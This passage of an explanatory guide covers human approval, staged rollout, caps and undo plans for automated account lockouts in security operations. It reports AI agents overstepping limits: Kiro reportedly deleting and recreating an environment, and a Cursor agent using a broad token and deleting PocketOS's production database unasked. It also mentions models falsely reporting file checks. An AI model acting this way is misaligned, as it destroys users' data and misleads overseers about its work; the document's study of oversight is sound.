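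Approvers also need to be able to check the evidence quickly. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, describe an assistant that two of them built while working as analysts in a university's SOC. The assistant could look up information but not change anything. It laid out its evidence the way analysts did in their own reports, and software later added a screenshot of the page behind each lookup. Analysts reused its output in more than 90% of cases, and the most frequent users saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time.

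Banstola and colleagues credit this mainly to how easily analysts could verify the output. That is plausible, but the study had no control group, and it compared measured times with analysts' own estimates of how long the manual work would take. A high rate of reuse could also mean that people stopped checking. The screenshots are still a good idea because they would reveal when a model's output reports a file check that never happened, as occurred with some models in Elastic's benchmark.

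Evidence against the verdict is the part of the approval request that teams are most likely to forget, because a model that proposes a lockout will naturally give reasons for it. Code can check a few standard facts, such as whether the IP address belongs to a known VPN and whether the employee has booked a trip. A second model can add any log entries that contradict the verdict. If neither finds anything, the request should say so and list the sources searched, so that the approver can notice a missing one. Code should also supply the links, since one analyst interviewed by Thurner and colleagues warned that a model's source citations aren't always reliable.

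Silence should never count as approval. If the system disables an account because nobody answered the request, that is an automatic action with a delay, because no person decided on the case. A temporary limit can protect the account while the request is open.

### An approval for one command

An approval should cover only the exact command the approver saw. The code can enforce this with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data it is computed from changes. When the approver clicks, the code computes a hash from the user ID, the system, the action and its duration. Just before sending the command, it computes the hash again from the command itself. If the two differ, the approval is void. This protects against a model that adds another account while the approver is reading, and against software that alters the command on its way, as Yang and colleagues observed with Claude Code.

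The approval should also expire, for example after five minutes, because by then the accountant may have called the help desk from Brazil and proved that she made the trip. The code should repeat its checks on the target immediately before acting.

Each approval should work only once. If a staff-directory job re-enables an account that was disabled with approval, the system must then request approval again, and the approver learns from the new request that something reversed the earlier action. If the approval were reusable, the system would disable the account again without the approver seeing the conflict.

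An attacker who has stolen an analyst's account could try to approve or refuse requests. The system should require a fresh sign-in with a second factor before each decision, or at least at the start of a short review session. Nobody should decide on a request about their own account. A "yes" reply to an email or chat message isn't enough, because an attacker with access to the analyst's messages could send one too.

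### Who should approve

The approver should be the person who can judge the consequences of the action, and that person may not work in the SOC. For example, a security analyst can assess a suspicious sign-in to the payroll account, but the payroll manager knows what happens if the account stops working tonight. The approver assignments below extend the four decision classes and, like those classes, have not been tested.

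| Class | Who decides | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | Not needed |
| 2 | Nobody in advance; an analyst reviews a sample afterwards | Not needed |
| 3 | An analyst on shift who could investigate the case without the model | For a cross-domain action, someone from the team that would repair the other system |
| 4 | The owner of the system or business process | Always, from another team |

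Class 4 needs two approvers, partly because a wrong grant can go unnoticed for weeks. A change to the sign-in policy might also lock out the person who approved it, so one of the two should have access to the emergency account. Some SOCs already require two people for other decisions. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that their team releases a playbook only after at least two people have agreed.

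A security chief in the same study asked who is responsible when a model makes a mistake: the analyst, the SOC manager, the chief or the vendor. Ghanem proposes a named owner outside the team that builds or runs the model. This owner decides which actions need approval and is accountable for the outcome. This is fairer than blaming the approver for everything. If an analyst had three minutes and an incomplete request, the owner who designed the process bears much of the responsibility.

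Amazon began requiring a second person's approval after a disputed outage. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* relays claims from four Financial Times sources that engineers caused two AWS outages by letting Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes without oversight. In December 2025, the tool reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a service for 13 hours.

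Amazon blames "misconfigured access controls" for the event and denies that AI caused it. It says the engineer had broader permissions than expected, that Kiro requests authorisation before acting, and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence. It also says the event affected one cost-tracking service in one of its two regions in mainland China.

Both accounts could be largely true. The tool may have chosen to delete the environment, and the deletion may have succeeded only because the engineer had too many permissions. But if Kiro requests authorisation by default, someone either approved the deletion or had turned off the request, and neither account shows which. An engineer who starts a task and then approves each step is also a weak check, because they already want the task to succeed.

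Amazon has since required peer review for access to production (live) systems, which would help under either explanation. Taken literally, though, the rule covers only who gets access, so an engineer with approved access could still let an agent delete something. For lockouts, the second person needs to review the command itself.

### Asking the account's owner

Asking the employee is often the fastest way to resolve a doubtful alert. The analyst must use a channel the attacker doesn't control, because an attacker with access to the employee's email could reply that everything is fine. Calling the phone number in the staff records is better, provided nobody has changed it recently. A number from an email signature or help-desk ticket isn't safe to use, because the attacker could have written either.

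The analyst should ask "Where have you signed in from today?" rather than "Are you in São Paulo?" An impostor can say yes to the second question, and so can an employee who isn't listening closely. If the accountant doesn't answer, her manager may know whether she is travelling.

The approver should treat the employee's answer as evidence and still make the decision. That evidence must be stronger when the action would grant access. Meta's Instagram assistant sent reset links to addresses that the requesters had supplied, and a help desk could make the same mistake by calling back a number that the caller has just given. Before resetting a second factor, the company should see the employee in person or have someone who knows them confirm their identity on a video call.

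### How many requests people can handle

If a SOC sends 100 requests a day for approval and each takes three minutes, reviewing them takes five hours. Three minutes is realistic for a short review. In the study by Kramer and colleagues, the median analyst took 3 minutes 23 seconds to read an incident and compare two summaries of it, but that task did not include deciding on a lockout.

If 10 of the 100 requests are wrong and the reviewer catches 60% of them, four get through every day, or about 120 a month. A second reviewer who works independently and also catches 60% would reduce that to 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 a day. The second review would take up to another five hours.

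The second reviewer helps less if both read the same model summary. Suppose the summary contains the decisive fact for six of the wrong requests, and each reviewer catches 90% of those. For the other four it omits the fact, and each reviewer catches only 15%. One reviewer still catches 60% overall and lets four through. But after two reviewers, the number is

6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.85² = 0.06 + 2.89 = 2.95

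So nearly three wrong requests get through instead of 1.6, and in almost all of them the summary left something out. More reviewers reading the same summary would catch few of them.

A colleague's opinion can also mislead the second reviewer. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites a study by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice made people less accurate whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human. The second reviewer should therefore work from the original records, without seeing the model's summary or the first reviewer's decision.

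Reducing the number of requests is usually better than adding reviewers. If only 30 of the 100 actions need approval, the same five hours allow ten minutes for each. Reviewers may not use the extra time well, but three minutes is too short to call an employee and wait for an answer. Ghanem predicts that, at high volumes, reviewing a sample of tightly limited automatic actions would catch more errors than approving every action. That prediction is untested, but it is a good reason to move suitable actions into class 2 by adding a timer.

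An average also doesn't show bursts. If 40 requests arrive within ten minutes, one reviewer needs two hours to review them, so most will lapse under a 30-minute limit. The screen should group requests that arrive together and highlight what they have in common. An approver who sees 40 separate "leaked credentials" alerts may approve them one after another, while a list of all 40 could reveal a shared fault like the one behind the Entra lockouts. The approver should still have to decide on each account, because a single button for the whole group would make it easy to lock out 40 people at once.

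### Testing approvers with planted requests

A team can't tell from ordinary approval records whether its approvers are checking anything. If 90 of 100 requests are right, someone who approves everything is correct 90% of the time. A careful reviewer who catches six of the ten wrong requests and never refuses a right one is correct 96% of the time. The team may not discover the wrong approvals, so the two reviewers could look identical.

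The team can test whether approvers catch errors by planting wrong requests, because it already knows the right answer to each one. A tester creates a planted request by changing one detail of an old case. The request might name a colleague with a similar user ID, apply to a whole department instead of one person, or omit a travel booking that is still in the original records. As in Bono's trial, the explanation in the request should fit the rest of the evidence, or approvers will spot the fake for the wrong reason. Past mistakes by the SOC's own model are the best basis for planted requests.

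The execution code must recognise planted test requests and discard any approval of them, since otherwise a test could lock out a real employee. Approvers should know that tests happen, but not when, and should see the result of each test as soon as they decide. Testers also need to count how often approvers refuse correct requests, because someone who refuses everything would catch every planted error but also block every correct action against a thief.

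A few tests aren't enough to judge an individual approver. If an approver catches 12 of 20 planted requests, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. With 60 of 100, the range narrows to 50–69%. A team that plants two requests a day needs 50 days to collect 100 results across all approvers, so it can assess the whole process much sooner than any one person.

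Some of the planted cases should come without any model output, as they did for Bono's control group. If approvers catch more errors in these cases, the model's verdict or explanation is hurting their judgment, and the team should change what the screen shows. These cases also give analysts practice in working without the model. One person Thurner and colleagues interviewed feared that SOCs would raise a generation that can't function without language models.

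Ghanem also suggests a simpler warning sign. If the model is known to be wrong some of the time and an approver never overrules it, that approver isn't reviewing its output. He cites evidence that people pay more attention when the reliability of automation varies, so planted errors may improve vigilance as well as measure it. But planted errors can't reveal every weakness, because even a perfect approver will miss a decisive fact that isn't in any record.

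### What EU law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) could require human review of an account suspension. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An indefinite suspension that stops a delivery driver from earning money might have such an effect, but a one-hour block on an employee's account probably doesn't.

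Article 22 allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person must be able to contest the decision and get a human to intervene. European data protection authorities expect meaningful human involvement, so Article 22 may still apply if an approver clicks "yes" without checking.

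The EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems and intervene or stop them. Ghanem notes that they must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. But these requirements cover only high-risk systems, and a tool that suspends accounts purely to stop attacks normally isn't one. It could become one if an employer also used it to evaluate workers' behaviour or decide whom to dismiss.

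The high-risk duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

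## How to stage an action so that it can be stopped and undone

Even a careful approver will sometimes lock out the wrong person, and class 2 actions run without an approver. A team can limit the damage by staging an action, which means starting where a mistake does little harm and continuing only while the results look right.

### Report-only mode

Microsoft's report-only mode logs what a policy would have done. It is a feature of Conditional Access, the part of Entra ID that checks further conditions after a user enters a password and before the user gets in. For example, a Conditional Access policy might require a second sign-in factor or a company-managed laptop.

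A SOC can treat its own lockout playbook the same way. The software logs each account it would have locked, and an analyst investigates the case as usual and notes whether the lock would have been right. This tests whether the model picks the right accounts, but not whether the command works. The team won't discover a missing AWS permission, for example, because the trial never sends AWS a command. So the team also has to run the real command on a test account.

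Miller (2025), in *What Tools Can Help Me Deploy and Manage Conditional Access?*, explains that Microsoft's version works mainly for Windows devices and can't fully evaluate a policy that requires the user to do something. He advises administrators to exclude Apple and Android devices, because the mode can prompt their users endlessly even though it is supposed to change nothing.

Trial results can also go out of date. Help Net Security's *Conditional Access enforcement change coming to Microsoft Entra* (2026) reported that Microsoft would change how it enforces policies that cover all resources with some exceptions. These policies would start to apply to some sign-ins they had previously let through. According to EntraDiff, a site that tracks Microsoft's documentation, the rollout began on 15 June. A trial of such a policy in May could have counted fewer challenges than the policy would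 produce after the change.

New rules should start inactive, even when a vendor creates them. Between November 2025 and early February 2026, a fault in a Microsoft settings page created two Conditional Access policies that some customers hadn't asked for. According to Microsoft's notice, which appears in itelio's *Microsoft Baseline Security Mode has automatically trigger Entra Conditional Access policy creation*, both were disabled drafts, so they affected nobody. The notice also warns that the administrator who opened the page might be listed as their creator, which could mislead an investigator.

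### The mildest step that is enough

When an account may be stolen, the response should use the mildest step that would keep the thief out.

| Step | Enough when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| End the sessions | The thief copied a session but doesn't know the password | The thief can sign in again |
| Ask for a stronger sign-in | The thief has the password but not the second factor | The user never registered a second factor |
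| Suspend for a set time | The thief can pass every sign-in check | Nobody investigates before the timer ends |
| Disable | An analyst has confirmed the theft | The alarm was false and nobody notices the lockout |

The sign-in log often shows which step is enough to stop an intruder. The thief in São Paulo used the Frankfurt accountant's password, so if the system only ended his session, he could sign in again. Asking for a second factor should stop him if he got in without one, but if he already used one, the system has to suspend the account.

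Asking for a stronger sign-in can backfire in the same way as resetting a second factor. If the user has no second factor registered and no policy protects registration, a thief with the password may be able to register one, according to Compass Security's *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings* (2026). The software should check for a registered factor first and go straight to suspension if there is none. Since July, Microsoft has prompted users without a second factor to register one after they sign in, according to Help Net Security. This should make such accounts rarer, although a thief who signs in first would presumably see the prompt too.

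If an AI agent behaves suspiciously, the team may be able to restrict it without also restricting the employee it works for. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray* (2026) describes Dynamic Permissions, which Microsoft announced in October. Each agent gets its own identity, and its permissions can shrink or expire when its task changes, while the employee keeps their normal access.

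### A new sign-in rule in five phases

A mistake in an organisation-wide sign-in policy can lock out everyone, so it makes sense to apply the policy to a small group first. Microsoft's Conditional Access Optimization Agent, which runs on the company's AI assistant for security teams, Security Copilot, automates much of this process. It checks daily for users and applications that no policy covers, then suggests a new policy or a change to an existing one.

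EntraDiff's *Review suggestions from the Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2026) shows that some of the agent's suggestions now draw on alerts from another security system, Defender, which makes the resulting rule a cross-domain action. An administrator needs a suitable role to open those alerts, so the team should check that whoever approves the rule can read the evidence for it.

The agent's own identity has narrow permissions. Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent Settings* lists eleven, of which ten only read data and one creates policies in report-only mode. According to that page, the agent can't create even a report-only policy by default, but according to Microsoft's overview of the agent, it can. An administrator should therefore check the setting itself.

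Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent phased rollout* describes how a policy goes from a trial to full use:

1. The policy starts in report-only mode and covers all users.
2. The agent proposes five phases, from groups where it expects little disruption to groups where it expects more. It considers their size, their activity and how earlier policies affected them.
3. An administrator reviews the plan, changes the groups if necessary and accepts it.
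4. The agent creates a second copy of the policy, which applies only to the first group. The original stays in report-only mode and keeps collecting data on everyone.
5. The administrator clicks to start each further phase, and can return to the previous one.

The second copy is necessary because, as Miller notes, a single policy can't be on for one group and report-only for another. If someone changes the policy's requirements for users during the rollout, the software cancels the rollout, which is sensible because the first group's results were for the old requirements.

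An earlier version of Microsoft's page also described an automatic mode, in which the agent started each phase on a schedule. The current page describes only the manual mode. Even if the automatic mode is still available, a person should start every phase, because a change to a sign-in policy is a class 4 action.

### What a 10% limit catches

According to Microsoft's page, the rollout pauses and the active policy returns to report-only mode if the new policy blocks more than 10% of sign-ins during any phase.

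| What happens in 200 sign-ins | Share blocked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The policy blocks 20 | 10.0% | The rollout continues |
| The policy blocks 21 | 10.5% | The rollout pauses |
| Ten people sign in 19 times each, and ten others try once and fail | 5.0% | The rollout continues with half the group locked out |
| The policy blocks only the payroll account, once | 0.5% | The rollout continues and payroll stops |
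| One program fails and retries 20 times | 10.5% | The rollout pauses because of one account |

The limit is based on sign-ins, which are a poor measure of how many people are affected. Someone who works normally may sign in many times a day, while a locked-out colleague may try once and then call the help desk. The percentage also doesn't reflect how important each account is. Three blocked sign-ins out of 200 are only 1.5%, even if they belong to the payroll account, the on-call administrator and the person who releases supplier payments. An account used once a month may not appear in the count at all.

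Microsoft's page doesn't specify how long the software counts or whether it waits for a minimum number of sign-ins. Without a minimum, one failure in the first eight sign-ins would be a 12.5% failure rate and would stop the rollout.

A team can cover these gaps with two alerts of its own on the sign-in log. One would count the different people the policy has blocked. The other would call an administrator at the first blocked sign-in by any account on a short list of critical accounts.

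There is little independent experience with the agent. When Microsoft presented it in 2025, Office 365 for IT Pros' *Bringing Artificial Intelligence to Entra ID Conditional Access* (2025) praised the idea but questioned the marketing, including a claim that the agent had "protected" 700,000 sign-ins when it had only analysed connection data. The article left the agent's real results to be judged from later experience. Six months later, Miller recommended considering the agent but warned administrators to check its policies for poor design choices. Neither source describes a live rollout, and no customer seems to have published a detailed account of one.

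Microsoft tested the planning step in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025), which gave 162 freelance administrators four tasks in a simulated small organisation. Those who saw the agent's suggestions wrote rollout plans that scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.72 for the others, and they took about 11 minutes instead of 16. However, a language model graded the plans, and safety and rollback counted for only 5% of the grade. The participants could only read the settings, so the trial did not test turning on a policy or the 10% limit.

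### A limit on lockouts

A cap stops the software after a fixed number of actions, regardless of the model's output. Suppose a faulty signal flags 2,000 accounts as stolen within a few minutes, much as in the Entra lockouts. A playbook capped at 20 lockouts an hour locks the first 20 accounts, halts and notifies an analyst, who notices that all 2,000 alerts have the same cause. Only 20 people lose access, so a help desk that can restore ten accounts an hour needs two hours to repair the damage instead of 200.

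The cap works only if the run stays halted until a person restarts it. If the software resumes each hour, it will lock out another 20 people every time, or about 1,260 people between Friday at 6 p.m. and Monday at 9 a.m.

A cap can also fail when the software processes alerts in parallel. Suppose the cap is 20 accounts, and the software has locked 19 and is processing 50 more alerts. If all 50 processes read the counter before any of them updates it, they will all go ahead, and the total will reach 69. Each process therefore has to reserve a place in the count before it sends the lock command. Several playbooks should share one counter, since three playbooks with separate caps of 20 could lock out 60 people.

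The cap also doesn't control which 20 people are affected. If the software processes the highest-risk accounts first, those 20 could include most of the finance department. The team can add a lower limit for each department.

In a real mass attack, the same cap leaves 1,980 stolen accounts open. An attacker could also use up the cap by making 20 unimportant accounts look stolen before using a valuable one. Giving milder steps a higher cap reduces this problem. For example, the software might sign out up to 200 people before it stops, because most of them can sign in again within minutes.

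A pause between runs limits only how often an agent runs. When an administrator changes an active policy, Microsoft's Conditional Access agent can start an extra run, but then has to wait before the next one. The settings page gives the wait as four hours in one place and six in another. Each run can still review up to 300 users and 150 applications, and Microsoft notes that nobody can stop or pause a run once it has started. That matters little while the agent only makes suggestions, but software that locks accounts should check for a stop signal before every command.

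### Deletion with a waiting period: PocketOS and Railway

PocketOS makes booking management software for car rental companies. In April 2026, the programming agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work for the company in a test environment. According to founder Jer Crane's account in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, the agent came across a credential that didn't match, tried to fix the problem without being asked, and deleted the company's production database in nine seconds with one call to Railway, its hosting provider.

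When asked afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and hadn't checked. A model's explanation of its own behaviour isn't reliable evidence of the cause, but whatever the cause, one unchecked call was enough to delete the database.

The agent found a Railway access token on the user's machine. Railway's response to the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token gave access to everything in the account. PocketOS had created it only to manage web domains, according to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which survives in an anonymous repost. Railway offered tokens limited to one project, but Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. Crane wanted tokens to be limited to particular operations as well, so that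 one for web domains couldn't delete anything.

Railway already had a safeguard for this mistake, but only in its dashboard, the website where customers manage their projects. Customers had 48 hours to cancel a deletion made there before it took effect, while a deletion through the programming interface (API) was immediate and permanent. Railway's staff knew about the difference. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee tells a customer who lost data on 13 April that the 48-hour period applies only to the dashboard. By 1 May, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) had announced the same 48-hour period for storage deleted through the API.

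The backups seemed to have disappeared too. PocketOS first restored a copy that was three months old. Crane writes that people came to collect cars that Saturday morning from companies that had no record of their bookings. More than 30 hours after the deletion, he still didn't know whether Railway could recover the rest. Railway later recovered all the data. It keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, and the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well.

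### What carries over to accounts

The waiting period also works well for account deletion. During it, nobody should be able to sign in, but the mailbox, group memberships and settings should stay intact. If the account keeps working until the final deletion, the delay gives a thief two more days to use it.

The delay has to apply to every way of deleting an account. A SOC's software normally uses the API, so a recovery period that exists only in the dashboard doesn't help. Missing information in a request should also delay the deletion. Abdelwahab describes Railway's deletion code, which did the opposite and deleted data at once when a request lacked certain details, such as the user.

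Forty-eight hours is a short period for undoing an account deletion. If a playbook deletes an account at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the period ends on Sunday evening, 15 hours before anyone returns to the office. The owner may also be on holiday for two weeks. Keeping a disabled account for a month has few drawbacks, so the team has little reason to delete it sooner.

But a recovery period can't reverse a disclosure. If a model wrongly gives a contractor access to the payroll records, someone can remove the access an hour later, but the contractor may already have copied the records. The delay therefore has to come before access is granted. A company might hold a new login for a day and notify the account's existing owner at a phone number or address already on file. Owners of the Instagram accounts could then have objected before strangers got in, but people who had really lost access to their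 accounts would have had to wait another day.

### Emergency access accounts

If every other safeguard fails, someone still has to be able to sign in and reverse the damage. CIAOPS's *Implementing a Phased Rollout of Conditional Access Policies Requiring Device Compliance* (2025), a guide for small businesses, lists at least two emergency access accounts among the preparations to make before any policy takes effect. Microsoft advises customers to exclude such accounts from policies that the Conditional Access agent creates.

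Emergency accounts need to be excluded from more than sign-in policies. A SOC playbook, attack disruption or a job that disables unused accounts could also lock one, and each has its own list of exceptions. The team needs to check every list, and check again whenever it adds an automation.

Administrators can tell the agent in plain language to leave out an emergency account. One of Microsoft's examples excludes the "Break Glass" group from any policy that requires multi-factor authentication. Taken literally, this doesn't exclude the group from a policy that requires a company-managed laptop. The instruction is also part of the model's prompt, and the model might not follow it, so an administrator should open the finished policy and confirm that it lists the exclusion. The agent helps a little by flagging policies with no exceptions as a lockout risk. To prevent lockouts, the code that executes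 commands should refuse any request containing an emergency account's ID.

An account exempt from every automatic rule is attractive to attackers. The team should protect it with a strong sign-in method, such as a physical security key, and alert several people whenever it is used. Having two such accounts gives little protection if both can fail together. For example, if both security keys are in the same office safe, nobody can sign in to either account when the office is closed.

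### An administrator, a laptop and cloud keys

Suppose security software finds a password-stealing program on the laptop of Jonas, one of a company's five administrators. Minutes later, someone uses his account to create a new access key in AWS. The response has to cover the laptop, the account and the keys.

Before changing anything, the software saves the current state of all three, including his roles, the status of each key and the programs that use it. It also calls another administrator and an engineer from the cloud team. Because the account is privileged, these two decide on every step that affects it or the keys.

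| Step | Who decides | Check afterwards | Prepared undo | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Isolate the laptop | The software | The device console shows it as isolated and new connections fail | Release it from isolation | Four hours, then it ends automatically |
| 2. End the account's sessions and block new sign-ins | Both people | The block is active, and the log shows no activity after a few minutes | Remove the block; Jonas signs in again | After one hour, both people decide again |
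| 3. Deactivate the new key and any others the thief could have copied | Both people | Each key is inactive, and AWS refuses calls that use it | Reactivate keys from the saved list | After two hours, the cloud team reviews each key |
| 4. Delete keys or remove roles | Both people, after the investigation | No program still uses the key | None for a deleted key | None |

Isolation can run unattended because the evidence comes from the laptop itself and the step expires, provided nothing important runs on the laptop. Isolation comes first because a thief who controls the laptop could capture Jonas's next sign-in. The account comes before the keys because an administrator whose keys stop working can create new ones. Isolating the laptop may alert the thief, who could already have copied a session to another machine, so the two people should receive the request for step 2 at the moment the laptop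 is isolated.

The team has to make sure in advance that the people on call can carry out these steps. Microsoft recently allowed its Entra Security Operator role to disable users and revoke their sessions. According to Help Net Security, this applies only to users who aren't administrators, so an analyst with that role couldn't block Jonas's account.

Each check has to read the actual state instead of relying on the reply to the command. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a Railway user reports that the API confirmed a deletion while the storage stayed in place. If a check fails, the sequence should stop and alert a person, but the steps that worked should stay in effect. Undoing everything because of an error in step 3 would put the infected laptop back on the network.

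When the time limits for the account and keys run out, the two people must make a new decision. Access isn't restored automatically, because the thief could then get an administrator account back by waiting.

The team needs separate undo plans for false alarms and real thefts. After a false alarm, the cloud team reactivates the old keys first because scheduled jobs may be failing, and then someone releases the laptop and unblocks the account. After a real theft, those steps would give the thief working keys. Jonas needs a clean laptop and new credentials before anyone unblocks his account, and his programs need new keys. The undo button should therefore appear only after someone confirms that the alarm was false.

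A later check can find what the repair missed. Gerke's *Microsoft verschärft die Identitätskontrolle* describes a new Entra feature that reports daily on accounts with too many or too few permissions. A daily report is too slow during an attack, but the next day's report could show that Jonas is missing a role or that an account still has one it shouldn't have.

### Whether staging gives an attacker time

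A team should use report-only mode and small groups while it is testing a rule or playbook, before an attack, so that these stages don't delay its response to a real one. Once someone has stolen an account, the response can start with a step that limits the thief immediately.

Ending sessions and blocking new sign-ins shut the thief out within minutes, even if he has the password and the second factor. Isolating the laptop cuts off a thief who is working through it, and deactivating a key stops programs that use it. All these steps are easy to reverse, so by the threshold formula they need less certainty than an indefinite lockout. Only the permanent steps have to wait, and the thief gains nothing from the delay while the block holds.

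Microsoft similarly says that attack disruption in its product for small businesses is partly meant to give the security team more time to finish the repair.

The objection is more convincing for new sign-in policies. If an administrator waits a week between phases, the fifth group gets no protection for four weeks. The agent leaves the groups with the greatest expected disruption until last, and these may include the people whose accounts a thief wants most. A company already under attack might reasonably protect its administrators first. Even then, it should start with one or two of them and make sure the emergency accounts work.

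### Rehearsing the undo

A written undo plan may depend on a permission that someone has since removed, or on a console that nobody can open during a lockout. The team can test the plan by setting up a test employee account, a spare laptop and a cloud key used by a harmless hourly job. It then runs the full response against them and asks whoever is on shift, preferably at night, to restore everything using only the incident record.

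Each rehearsal should be timed until the test employee can work again, not just until the administrator clicks "enable". The employee should be able to sign in to email and the accounting software and use the laptop on the network, and the hourly job should have succeeded. Software can then compare the saved state with the new one and list any missing group or role. If five rehearsals take between 12 and 50 minutes, future approval requests should give the recovery time as 50 minutes.

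Later rehearsals can include the problems that make real repairs difficult:

- The response locks out the person who normally does the repair.
- One of the commands fails halfway through.
- The job that compares the staff list with the directory runs before the repair is finished.
- Someone clicks "undo" twice.

The team should also practise stopping a run. A tester can put 50 harmless commands in the queue, press the stop button after the tenth has run and count how many more run. If the remaining 40 all run, the button only prevents new verdicts and doesn't stop commands already in the queue.

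Emergency accounts need a separate drill in which someone signs in with each one, confirms that it can re-enable a locked administrator account, and checks that the alert reaches the right people. If only one employee knows where the security key is, the drill should take place while that employee is away.

The team should test its data backups by restoring one instead of just checking that one exists. PocketOS might have learned from such a test that its latest usable backup was three months old. It could also have asked Railway in advance whether anyone there could recover a deleted database and how long that would take.
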